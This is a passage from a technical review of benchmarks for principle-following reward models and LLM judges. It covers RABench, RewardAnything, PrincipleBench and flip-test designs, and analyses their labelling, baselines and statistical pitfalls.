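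Yu and colleagues write that every pair of answers within the run needs enough support, but the pseudocode compares each answer only with the one just before it. Suppose judge 1 scores A, B, C and D as 5, 4, 3 and 2, judge 2 as 3, 4, 4 and 4, judge 3 as 3, 3, 4 and 4, and judge 4 as 3, 3, 3 and 4. Counting ties as support, three judges support each step from one answer to the next, so the full order A, B, C, D passes even though three of the four judges score D above A. A case this bad requires several ties, but milder versions need fewer.

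Two human annotators then checked each merged ranking independently, and Yu and colleagues kept only the rankings that both accepted. The annotators agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. If they accepted rankings at the same rate, these figures imply that each accepted about 85% and both accepted about 79%, so the 1,002 rankings kept would have come from roughly 1,260. This check could remove rankings with an obviously misplaced answer. But the annotators had to accept or reject a whole list of eight or nine answers, and they could easily miss one answer ranked a few places too low.

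### The leaderboard

The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, overall and for each type of prompt, along with Kendall's tau. The three models marked with an asterisk are discriminative reward models, which score each answer separately. The others rank the whole list of answers at once.

| Model | Accuracy | Tau | Chat | Code | Safety | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 | 0.65 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 81.8 |
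| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9 | 0.65 | 81.6 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 | 0.61 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 84.3 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8 | 0.60 | 76.0 | 63.5 | 83.3 | 72.0 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM* | 71.4 | 0.43 | 73.6 | 64.3 | 82.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 0.53 | 71.7 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 66.6 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B* | 64.8 | 0.30 | 66.1 | 62.7 | 69.8 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3 | 0.31 | 65.3 | 61.9 | 69.2 | 59.8 |
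| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2* | 63.0 | 0.26 | 64.7 | 60.3 | 67.6 | 58.6 |

GPT-4.1 and RewardAnything are effectively tied. GPT-4.1 is 0.6 points ahead on accuracy, and RewardAnything is very slightly ahead on tau. Three of the top four models also helped write the labels, and the fourth, RewardAnything, was trained on labels from the same four judges.

The leaderboard has no reward models that compare answers two at a time. Yu and colleagues call pairwise comparison computationally infeasible on long lists, since ranking ten answers that way can take 45 calls to the judge. Comparing the answers in all of RABench would take 31,806 comparisons, or twice that to run each pair in both orders. RM-Bench has 11,943 pairs, so judging each RABench pair once would take less than three times as many comparisons. This would be expensive with a judge that reasons at length, but a well-funded team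 could afford it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy looks too low for its tau of 0.60. Without ties, that tau corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%, which would put Gemini close to DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-8B shows a similar mismatch. These two models also have the lowest scores on a third measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives the most weight to the top of the ranking. Poor rankings can still score well on NDCG. If four answers have gold scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, a common version of the formula gives even the reverse order 0.75 out of 1. On RABench, Skywork reaches 0.91 with an accuracy of only 63.0%, while Gemini gets 0.84.

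Failed outputs would explain this pattern. If a judge sometimes returned no usable ranking, and Yu and colleagues counted those cases as zero for accuracy and NDCG but left them out of tau, a failure rate of about 9% would account for Gemini's accuracy. Gemini's RM-Bench results in the same paper also suggest failed outputs. It scores 36.6% on mathematics, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and a leading model of 2025 is unlikely to have systematically chosen the wrong solutions. The team limited outputs to 2,048 tokens in its own inference setup. If the same limit applied to Gemini, which reasons before it answers, many of its verdicts may have been cut off. Its 72.8% on RABench is therefore weak evidence about how well it follows principles.

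GPT-4.1's lead over FsfairX varies by domain, from 1.2 points on safety prompts to 15.1 on mathematics and 18.1 on code. Part of its overall lead may therefore come from being better at judging code and mathematics, whatever the principle is. The results by category of principle are consistent with this explanation, since GPT-4.1 leads by 15.8 points on logic, where principles tend to agree with general quality, but by only 5.5 on tone.

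The judge prompt helps explain why the safety items are so easy. It tells judges to put the principle above typical general preferences but not to endorse harmful content. It also reserves the top score for answers that combine perfect adherence with "excellent quality". The labelling judges apparently received the same prompt, since Yu and colleagues say they used it for all models unless they state otherwise. An answer that helps with a crime is therefore likely to rank low under almost any principle, and a reward model trained to penalise harmful answers will rank it low without using the principle.

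The paper's worked example, with RewardAnything as the judge, shows how the two standards interact. The principle is the one about gentle teasing, and the prompt asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. One answer is a stiff refusal with no humour. Another opens playfully and then begins to give instructions that involve a knife, a screwdriver and pliers. RewardAnything scores the refusal 1 and the instructions 2, which fits the principle, but its ranking contradicts these scores by placing the refusal above the instructions. This is the only pair where the principle and harmlessness conflict.

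### Whether the discriminative models saw the principle

FsfairX was not trained to follow principles, but it matches Qwen3-8B, which was given the principle, and beats GPT-4.1 Nano by 7 points. How to interpret its score depends partly on whether it was also given the principle, which Yu and colleagues don't report for any of the three discriminative models on RABench. They describe putting the principle, the prompt and the answers into the judge's prompt only for generative models.

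The RABench team says that in its RM-Bench experiment it passed the principle to the other reward models as a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). It can't have done this for every model in its results, because some rows, such as those for Nemotron-340B-Reward and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, repeat the numbers from the original RM-Bench paper. It could have done so for the three discriminative models on the RABench leaderboard, which it seems to have run itself. It may have given them the principle in the same way on RABench.

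There is little reason to think that the three models used the RM-Bench principle, which told judges to put accuracy above length and presentation. All three still scored 35 to 41 points higher when the correct answer had the more elaborate style than when the wrong answer did. A model that acted on the principle would have had a much smaller gap.

The three models therefore probably ranked the RABench answers by generic preference. If so, the best of them got 71.4% of the pairs right without using the principle, only 11 points below GPT-4.1. Two of the discriminative models, FsfairX and Skywork, are within a point of each other on RM-Bench, but FsfairX is 8.4 points ahead on RABench. If neither uses the principle, FsfairX's generic preferences must happen to agree more often with these 50 principles.

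### RewardAnything

RewardAnything-8B is Qwen3-8B with further training. It takes the principle, the prompt and all the answers in one call, writes out its reasoning, then scores each answer from 1 to 5 and ranks them. Yu and colleagues trained it on about 4,000 rankings from the same four judges and the same consensus algorithm, but without the human check. The prompts came from a different dataset, the Skywork reward model's training set.

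The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes 20 evaluations of the same list, a formula rates each one, and training makes those rated above the group's average more likely. The formula gives a weight of 0.85 to agreement with the gold label and 0.15 to format, which includes whether the scores and the ranking are consistent. Agreement depends on the scores as well as the order of the answers. If the gold scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two answers lowers the rating more than swapping the last two. A score close to the gold score gets partial credit.

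This training raised accuracy on RABench from 71.3% to 81.9%. Yu and colleagues then changed one part at a time to see which parts the gain depended on:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RewardAnything-8B | 81.9 |
| Without the format reward | 78.5 |
| Reward for exact matches only | 78.2 |
| No written reasoning when judging | 73.9 |
| Trained on pairs instead of whole lists | 73.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3 |
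| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3 |

Training on pairs gained less than 2 points, compared with 10.6 for the full method. Yu and colleagues conclude that whole lists teach the model finer distinctions. The model trained on pairs may instead have done badly because RABench involves ranking eight or nine answers at once. Yu and colleagues do not say how they tested that model, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

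Turning off the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 8 points overall and by 14 points in mathematics, where it fell to 65.3%, slightly below the untrained Qwen3-8B. Reasoning could help the model work out what the principle requires or check whether an answer is correct. The large drop in mathematics suggests that checking accounts for a good part of the benefit. On chat prompts, which usually require less calculation, accuracy fell by 6.8 points.

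Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the gold outputs, left the model 9 points worse than before training. Yu and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. The training examples, as described, contain scores and rankings but no reasoning, so imitating them may also have taught the model to stop reasoning. A version trained and tested without any principles scored 67.4%, still well above chance.

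On RM-Bench, Yu and colleagues reported 86.4% for RewardAnything and called it the best overall result. Wang and colleagues corrected the figure to 83.1% after the maintainers of the RM-Bench leaderboard noticed that it did not match the scores for the four domains, which are 76.7% in chat, 90.3% in mathematics, 75.2% in code and 90.2% in safety. RM-Bench weights the domains equally, which gives 83.1%. Wang and colleagues showed that weighting them by their number of prompts gives 86.4%. That figure is higher because mathematics and safety, RewardAnything's best domains, make up almost three quarters of the prompts.

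The correction puts RewardAnything slightly behind the strongest competitor in the original table overall. That competitor, the reward model RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B, has 83.9%, which was already an equal-weight average. RewardAnything still leads on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, with a corrected score of 81.5% against 76.7%.

RewardAnything's ability to look past formatting comes partly from its base model, Qwen3-8B. In Yu and colleagues' results, which use the uncorrected averaging, Qwen3-8B without RewardAnything's training scores 76.4% on easy pairs and 74.4% on hard ones when given the same principle. That gap is even smaller than RewardAnything's. The training made the model more accurate at every level of difficulty.

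### Availability and later use

Other researchers have had no easy way to run RABench. In September 2025, Wang and colleagues described it as labelled by language models and "not publicly available yet", and built their own test set, PrincipleBench. In June 2026, the page for Yu and colleagues' paper on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, linked to two models but no dataset. The team's project page offers the RewardAnything model and software for running it, but it describes RABench without a visible download link.

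Later work on reward models has used other benchmarks instead of RABench. *OpenRubrics* (2025) presents a judge that scores answers with a written rubric, which is close to the ability RABench is meant to measure. It evaluates the judge on RewardBench, RM-Bench and several instruction-following sets. The researchers adapted two of those sets by sampling two answers from the same model, one that met all the stated constraints and one that broke some of them. This avoids the large differences in ability among RABench's ten models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests a newer type of reward model on five benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench.

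Most RABench results therefore still come from the original paper, which tested models from 2025 and earlier. Nobody outside the team can easily check how often the consensus algorithm misplaced an answer, how many of Gemini's outputs failed, or what a given discriminative model scores with and without the principle.

### New answers for every principle

On their project page, Yu and colleagues say that the same answers to the same prompt should rank differently under "be concise" and "be detailed", and that current reward models struggle to adapt. RABench doesn't test this directly, because the ten models wrote each set of answers for one combination of prompt and principle. If a prompt appears again with another principle, it comes with new answers.

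Suppose two items contain the same question about how vaccines work, one with the principle "be concise" and the other with "be detailed". In the first item, all ten models' answers are meant to be short. The strong models produce short, correct answers, while some of the weak models ramble or leave out the main point. In the second, the answers are meant to be long, and the strong models again do better. A judge could therefore do well on both items by ranking the answers by general quality, without distinguishing between the two principles.

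A flip test would put the short and long answers to the vaccine question in one list and have the judge rank that list once under each principle.

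## PrincipleBench and the scores of models that never see the principle

PrincipleBench, the test set that Wang and colleagues built in place of RABench, has 487 human-labeled pairs of answers, each with one of seven principles.

PrincipleBench's labels come from unpublished notes that annotators made while comparing pairs of answers for an earlier dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference. The notes recorded whether an answer contained incorrect information, left out key information, missed a requirement, repeated itself, included irrelevant material, had awkward phrasing or formatting, or used the wrong language. Wang and colleagues obtained the notes for a part of the dataset that is never used for training, and reworded each defect as a principle. For example, "contains repetitions" became "avoidance of repetition". They kept a pair only if one answer met the principle, the other failed it and all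 three annotators agreed. The pairs cover general chat, science and mathematics, 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages.

### A lead of ten pairs

Two of the NVIDIA team's models take a principle as input: the scalar yes-or-no model and a generative model that reasons in writing first, then gets its score in the same way. For comparison, the team trained a Bradley-Terry model on preferences between similar answers, without giving it any principle.

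| Model | Sees the principle | Pairs right | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA scalar model | yes | 446 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | no | 437 | 89.7 |
| NVIDIA Bradley-Terry model | no | 436 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | no | 426 | 87.5 |
| NVIDIA generative model | yes | 408 | 83.8 |
| Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM | not stated | 400 | 82.1 |
| RM-R1 (32B) | no, writes its own criteria | 360 | 73.9 |
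| RewardAnything-8B | yes | 358 | 73.5 |
| R3 (14B) | yes | 327 | 67.2 |

The paper reports only percentages. The percentages for the seven principles fit groups of 32, 94, 59, 39, 24, 89 and 150 pairs, and the counts are inferred from these sizes.

The scalar model with the principle judged ten more pairs correctly than the Bradley-Terry model without it, a lead of 2.1 points. That lead is small, since each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Both models judged the same pairs, so a sharper test would use only the pairs that one model got right and the other got wrong, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many there were. The scalar model made 41 errors and the Bradley-Terry model made 51. If they shared 25 of these, the scalar model alone would be wrong on 16 pairs and the Bradley-Terry model alone on 26, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about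 one time in six. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the lead only if the models shared at least 36 errors.

Nine of the ten pairs come from the code questions, where the score was 128 to 119. On general chat, the largest domain, the scalar model got 186 of 209 pairs right, fewer than any of the three scalar models that never saw the principle.

Even a solid lead would not show that the principle made the difference, because the two models were also trained on different labels. The Bradley-Terry model was trained on preferences, and the other on principles that DeepSeek-V3 had extracted from annotators' written feedback, each with a "yes" or "no". On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, Wang and colleagues changed only the principle, using "accuracy of information" for every question instead of the principle they had chosen for each question type. The scalar model's score fell from 83.6% to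 81.9% on RM-Bench and from 76.3% to 70.9% on JudgeBench.

Some of that drop seems to be a reaction to wording. For JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the chosen principle was "accuracy", and changing it to the near-synonym "accuracy of information" lowered the score by 3.9 points. For the reasoning questions, the paper lists "ethical compliance" as the chosen principle. Unless that is a misprint, the model scored 5 points higher with an irrelevant principle than with a relevant one. A change in score when the principle changes is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the principle.

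### Virtues that tend to come together

The Bradley-Terry model's choices are a reasonable proxy for general preference, and they matched the gold label in 436 of 487 pairs. So in about nine pairs out of ten, general preference and the principle favor the same answer, and a judge can ignore the principle and still choose correctly.

This follows from what the principles are. Factual accuracy, completeness of essential information and adherence to the prompt's requirements account for 333 of the 487 pairs, and together they nearly define a good answer. The other four principles concern faults that nobody wants. Faults also tend to occur together, since a model that misreads a question is likely to leave things out and add things that don't belong. Requiring all three annotators to agree probably strengthened the effect, because it favours pairs whose faults are easy to see.

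A pair that separated the two standards might have a correct answer that states its conclusion three times and a wrong answer that repeats nothing. Under "avoidance of repetition" the wrong answer should win, but a model with good general taste would choose the correct one. The scores imply that PrincipleBench contains at most a few such pairs.

Language compliance is a partial exception. An otherwise excellent answer may be in English when the user wrote in Korean. The two ready-made Nemotron scalar models got only 16 of these 24 pairs right, while NVIDIA's generative model, which saw the principle, got all 24. But NVIDIA's Bradley-Terry model got 20 without seeing it, and 24 pairs are too few to be strong evidence.

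A developer whose criteria are these seven can expect an ordinary reward model of this size to do nearly as well as one that reads principles. The labels are sound, but the score provides very little evidence of how a model would do under a principle like "keep it under fifty words" or "tease the user gently".

### The same check on RABench

Yu and colleagues ran a version of this check when they trained and tested RewardAnything without principles, and its score on RABench fell from 81.9% to 67.4%. Even if each of the 1,002 rankings counts as a single observation, the standard error of that gap is at most about 2 points, so the 14.5-point drop is too large to be sampling noise.

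Guessing would score 50% on either benchmark. On PrincipleBench, the best model scores 41.6 points above guessing, and the Bradley-Terry model scores 39.5 points above it without seeing a principle. The criterion can therefore account for 2.1 points, or about 5%, of the best model's lead over guessing. On RABench, the full model scores 31.9 points above guessing and the version without principles scores 17.4 points above it, which leaves 14.5 points, or 45% of the full model's lead, for the criterion.

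The 45% is probably too high. The version without principles was trained on labels that depended on principles it wasn't shown, so the same kind of answer was labeled good in one example and bad in the next, which is a poor way to learn general preferences. If the baseline is instead FsfairX's 71.4%, which probably also reflects general preference, the criterion accounts for 10.5 points, or about a third.

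The share also varies by type of prompt. RewardAnything beats the higher of these two baselines by 17.6 points on code, 11.4 on mathematics, 8.0 on chat and only 1.8 on safety. As with GPT-4.1's lead, some of the gain on code and mathematics may come from better checking of the answers. Still, seeing the criterion can raise scores far more on RABench than on PrincipleBench, probably because some of RABench's 50 principles ask for things that a good answer would not have anyway.

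### Why the generative models score lower

Every generative reward model on PrincipleBench scored below every scalar one. Wang and colleagues suggest that generative reward models give too much weight to correctness, and too little to things like repetition and clarity, because they usually start from reasoning models, whose training rewards correct answers in mathematics and code.

| Principle | Pairs | Scalar, with principle | Bradley-Terry, without | Generative, with principle |
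|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of expression | 32 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Accuracy of facts | 94 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 84.0 |
| Alignment with prompt | 59 | 94.9 | 89.8 | 79.7 |
| Avoidance of repetition | 39 | 100 | 89.7 | 82.1 |
| Language compliance | 24 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Completeness of essential information | 89 | 92.1 | 88.8 | 82.0 |
| Adherence to prompt requirements | 150 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 84.0 |

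Some of the results are consistent with this. NVIDIA's generative model scores 18 points lower than the scalar model on repetition and 15 points lower on alignment with the prompt, but only 5 points lower on accuracy. It also beats the scalar model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where the labels mostly depend on correctness.

But a judge that gives too much weight to correctness should score higher on accuracy than on the other principles, and none of the generative models clearly does. NVIDIA's scored 84.0% on accuracy and 83.7% on the other six principles combined. The other four scored lower on accuracy than on the rest, some slightly and some by a lot. RewardAnything scored 61.7% on accuracy and 76.3% on the rest. The paper doesn't report whether the generative models' errors on the repetition pairs are concentrated where the repetitive answer is the more correct one, which would be a direct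 test.

The scoring rule explains part of the gap for some models. Models that compare two answers have to be right in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% for models that score each answer separately. If a model scores s under this rule and is right in exactly one order on a share d of the pairs, its average accuracy over both orders is s + d/2. Since d can't exceed 1 − s, that average lies between s and (1 + s)/2.

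RewardAnything's average over the two orders would therefore be between 73.5% and 86.8%. Based on the scores that Wang and colleagues report, it was right in exactly one order on 17% of JudgeBench pairs. At the same rate, its PrincipleBench average would be 82.0%, and the strict rule would account for about half of its 16-point deficit against the Bradley-Terry model. PrincipleBench seems to be easier than JudgeBench, so the real effect may be smaller. If the strict rule also applied to RM-R1 and R3, their averages could not exceed 87.0% and 83.6%. All three models would still be behind the Bradley-Terry model at their upper limits, though Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM, with an upper limit of 91.1%, might not be.

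NVIDIA's own generative model rates each answer separately, so the rule doesn't affect it, but it is still 38 pairs behind the scalar model. One difference is that the scalar model started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the generative one from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A scalar version built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 11 points lower on RM-Bench and 12 points lower on JudgeBench, so size matters a good deal for these judges. Perhaps written reasoning makes up for a smaller model when there is a calculation to check, but helps less in judging whether a paragraph is relevant.

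The yes-or-no format could also lower the generative model's score, because its verdict is mostly fixed by the time it finishes reasoning. If the verdict is "No" for both answers, the ranking depends on small differences in the model's confidence.

Training data probably matters too. The two best generative models were trained on data from HelpSteer3, the collection that PrincipleBench comes from, and scored above 82%. The other three scored below 74%. Because the models differ in so many ways, the table is poor evidence that writing out the reasoning makes a judge worse at following principles.

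### Leaving room for the criterion

Anyone who builds a test like this should publish two baseline scores, one from the same judge without the principle and one from the best available reward model that doesn't take a principle as input. They should also include pairs in which the generally better answer breaks the principle, and report the score on those pairs separately.

The share of pairs in which the principle favors the generally worse answer matters more than the size of the test. A judge that ignores the principle but picks the generally better answer 90% of the time scores 82% if these pairs make up a tenth of the test, and 50% if they make up half.

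NVIDIA could use HelpSteer3 to find pairs in which the preferred answer fails the principle, because the dataset also records which answer people preferred overall. Selecting pairs by human preference would be better than collecting those that a particular reward model gets wrong. The second method would lower that model's score by construction, as happened to ChatGPT on LLMBar.

A benchmark can reasonably leave in some overlap between its criteria and general preferences, because a test made up entirely of conflicts would misrepresent ordinary use. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests judgments made for a particular user, reward models score 70–75% without seeing the user's profile. The paper attributes this to overlap between personal and general preferences, which it regards as a normal part of real preferences. But a score of 80% on such a test should be read as 5 to 10 points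 above that baseline, not as 30 points above guessing.

Some benchmarks from 2026 come closer to this. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs from existing test sets for *RubricBench*. They kept pairs with complex instructions, faulty reasoning, or a worse answer that looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Experts then wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions for each instruction, without seeing the answers.

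Seven judges scored between 38.8% and 57.3% accuracy without these rubrics, and between 73.4% and 85.3% with them. The gains ranged from 25 points for Gemini-3-Pro to 46 for DeepSeek-v3.2. Three scalar reward models, which had no rubric, scored between 47% and 50%. General preference is almost useless on this set, so a model can't score high by relying on it.

Part of the gain might come from working through a checklist, whatever is on it, since the judges without a rubric gave their verdicts directly. Zhang and colleagues also had each judge write its own rubric first, which provides a control. The judges still scored 22 to 28 points higher with the experts' rubrics than with their own.

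The experts' rubrics also contain insight that a judge might lack. One instruction, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", gives no interest rate. The expert's rubric requires the answer to notice this and ask for the rate, so the judge doesn't have to work out that a confident calculation would be wrong. The gain therefore comes both from following a standard and from being told something useful about the task. *PReMISE* (2026) uses the same comparison to test the rubric itself, which should help a judge predict human preferences better than it does without the rubric.

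When a judge checks one answer against one rubric item, the relevant baseline is instead how well a model can predict the verdict from the item alone. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on rubric items from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by clinicians. Without seeing the answers, the classifier predicted the verdicts of the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, better than chance, with scores above 0.8 in some cases. This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some items are harder to satisfy than others. Even a perfect judge would fail more answers on an item that demands an exact dose than on one that asks for a polite tone. But raw agreement on such items does start well above zero. Tests with pairs largely avoid the problem, because "avoidance of repetition" on its own gives no hint about which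 of two answers meets it.

DyCoBench-1K, a test for judges of AI-generated images, deliberately includes pairs of images whose order reverses when the criterion changes. In *DyCoRM*, Qian, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing image scorers on it, adding the criterion to the text prompt. The scorers agreed with people's overall preference 64% to 73% of the time, but with their preference under a single criterion only 48% to 51% of the time. One would expect this pattern from models that judge overall appeal regardless of the criterion.

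The numbers need confirmation, though, because separate measurements of eight different models would hardly ever show identical gaps. Under a single criterion, all eight scorers do exactly 1.3 points worse when the second image is better than when the first is, and exactly 7.6 points worse on ties.

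## Keeping the answers fixed and changing the criterion

If every pair of answers in a flip test appears under two criteria, one favouring each answer, a judge that ignores the criterion gives the same verdict both times and scores exactly 50%. Researchers can therefore work out this criterion-blind baseline in advance, while on most benchmarks they have to measure it.

This design gives the most direct evidence of whether a judge uses the criterion. Because the answers stay the same, differences in difficulty between pairs can't explain a change of verdict, and even excellent general taste doesn't help the judge.

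Accuracy on such a test also limits how often the verdict can flip correctly. Let b be the share of pairs on which the judge is right under both criteria, and w the share on which it is wrong under both. On all other pairs the verdict sticks and exactly one of the two is right, so

accuracy = 50% + (b − w)/2.

A judge with 90% accuracy is therefore right under both criteria on 80% to 90% of the pairs. At 60% accuracy, that share could be as low as 20%.

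### Verdicts that change without a reason

Many judges give different verdicts when asked the same question again, so a flip rate needs to be compared with how often the verdict changes when the criterion stays the same. Suppose a judge ignores the criterion and picks answer A at random 70% of the time. Its verdict will differ between two runs in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases, whether or not the criterion changes. Its accuracy is still about 50%, but a reader who sees only the 42% might think the judge partly follows the criterion.

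*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that pair. At that rate, two runs would disagree about 14% to 24% of the time, depending on how the instability is spread across the pairs. It was spread very unevenly. About 30% of the questions never produced a change, while for 28% of them, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the majority. These figures are probably high for ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and varied their order between runs, so the figures also include the effect of the judges' preference for a position.

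Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, built the control into a related test. They kept a rubric's descriptions but reversed the numbers attached to them, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst. The criterion's meaning is unchanged, so each reversed score s should match the original score once converted to 6 − s. They compared how often the two matched with how often the judge repeated its own score when nothing had changed.

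Agreement after the reversal is misleading unless it is compared with how often a judge repeats its own scores when nothing changes. On SummEval, a set of summaries, Google's Gemma-4-31B gave matching scores 80.8% of the time after the reversal, and GPT-5.4 81.9%. But when nothing changed, Gemma repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by about 17 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 4. Agreement fell by more than 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and test set, and in 25 of those the confidence interval for the drop lay entirely above zero. The judges' tendency to give good answers high numbers seems to partly persist even when the rubric calls for low ones.

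The verdict has to change in a flip test and stay the same in a scale reversal. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires a valid judge to do both, although its tests edit the answers instead of the criterion. The repeat-run control is still uncommon. *JudgeSense* (2026) mentions one earlier study that counted flips on safety rubrics only where they exceeded the judge's baseline variation. Scalar reward models don't need the control because they return the same number every time for the same input.

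### Two good answers and two opposed contexts

Pitis and colleagues built their "reasonable preference reversal" datasets in 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo. They began with 42,000 prompts that had no explicitly correct answer. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo received six categories from a list of 40, such as economic feasibility or humour, and wrote two specific criteria from different categories. It then wrote two answers, one meant to be better under each criterion. Both answers had to be good enough for a competent assistant to have written them.

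GPT-4 Turbo was instructed not to pair directly opposed criteria, such as conciseness and detail. In a second pass, it checked each proposal against five requirements and rejected those that failed any of them. About 32,000 prompts were left.

GPT-4 Turbo then replaced each criterion with a scenario of up to 100 words that only implied the criterion. After another round of filtering, Pitis and colleagues had 10,167 pairs of answers for training and 1,000 for testing, each with two criteria and two scenarios.

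One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion is that the essay give nutritional facts and history, and the matching scenario is a student writing for a nutrition class. One answer fits this criterion by discussing vitamin C and the topping's Canadian origin. The second criterion is that the essay cover the effect on the food industry, and its scenario is a student preparing for a business competition. The other answer fits that one by discussing sales and market reach.

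The table gives accuracy in percent. Prometheus-2 received both answers together and picked one. The other judges scored each answer separately, so the order of the answers did not affect their results.

| Model | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| UltraRM-13B (scalar) | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
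| RM-Mistral-7B (scalar) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 50.3 | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, base model | 49.6 | 72.6 | 66.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B after fine-tuning | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

The scores without context are close to 50%, but would be exactly 50% if Pitis and colleagues had tested each pair under both contexts, so they probably tested each pair under only one. If so, we can't tell from these results how often a verdict flipped.

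Two ordinary scalar reward models, trained without any criteria, got about 87% right when the researchers put the criterion in the prompt. Such models learn to score answers to a prompt, and a criterion in the prompt looks like part of the user's request, so they can respond to it to some degree without special training.

These pairs are easy, though, and Pitis and colleagues say they chose validity over difficulty. The researchers agreed with the labels on 97 of 100 criterion items. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each answer to suit a criterion, so the answer tends to repeat the criterion's subject. In the pizza example, a program that picked the answer with more words about economics would get the second criterion right. The scenarios make such word matching harder because they don't state the criterion, and every model scored lower on them.

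### Criteria that favour the worse answer

A judge that uses the criterion only to break near-ties would do very well on the reversal datasets, because both answers in each pair are good and there is little reason to prefer either without the criterion. Suppose a judge adds a general quality score to a score for the criterion. If the answers have quality scores of 7.2 and 7.0, an extra half point for the second answer on the criterion would reverse the verdict. If the quality scores are 8 and 4, the same half point would leave the verdict unchanged.

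Pitis and colleagues tested the harder case with 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where people had voted for one of two answers. They told the judges that they wanted bad examples and that poor answers should get higher ratings. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human vote. The last column shows how often it would have agreed if it had reversed every verdict it gave without a criterion.

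| Model | No criterion | "Bad examples" criterion | Complete reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 77.1 | 71.9 | 22.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 64.8 | 22.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B after fine-tuning | 77.2 | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0 | 39.3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8 | 35.2 | 22.2 |

UltraRM got 87.6% right on the reversal pairs with a criterion, but here it still preferred the better answer nearly as often as before. The two large chat models went most of the way to a complete reversal. A request for bad answers is unusual, and a developer might want a reward model to resist it, but the same weakness would matter under a reasonable criterion, such as brevity, whenever the answer that meets it is otherwise worse.

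*Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers several media, makes a similar comparison with ordinary criteria. The researchers first asked each judge for its preference without a criterion, then split the pairs by whether that preference matched the gold label under the criterion. When the judges saw the criterion, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 26.32% lower on the conflicting pairs than on the matching ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.50% lower. A judge that ignored the criterion would get almost every matching pair right and almost every conflicting pair wrong, so both models were clearly using it. Part of the gap may come from pairs that the judge misread, since it would probably make the same mistake with and without the criterion.

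### What fine-tuning changed

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned RM-Mistral-7B on about 34,000 examples. These consisted of one criterion and one scenario for each training pair, plus 13,333 ordinary comparisons with a vague context such as "Overall quality". Accuracy rose by 12 points on the criteria and 21 on the scenarios. But the test items came from the same process as the training items, so the model could have learned GPT-4 Turbo's way of matching answers to criteria.

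Multifaceted Bench is a better check because other researchers made it and the model had not trained on it. It also pairs one prompt with different system prompts that favour different answers. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on this benchmark from 67.9% to 78.7%.

Training on a different dataset, the Preference Collection, had no such effect. It pairs answers with written criteria, but training on 40,000 of its examples lowered accuracy on Multifaceted Bench to 64.1%. The criterion barely matters on the matching test set, where the original RM-Mistral-7B scored 89.4% without it and 91.5% with it. If the criterion and general quality nearly always agree in the training data, the model can learn to predict the labels from quality alone.

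### Multi-Crit: several human verdicts on each pair

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, November 2025) tests judges that read both text and images, and it uses human labels instead of GPT-4 Turbo's. It has 425 prompts, each with an image and two answers, and 1,425 human judgments, each made under a single criterion.

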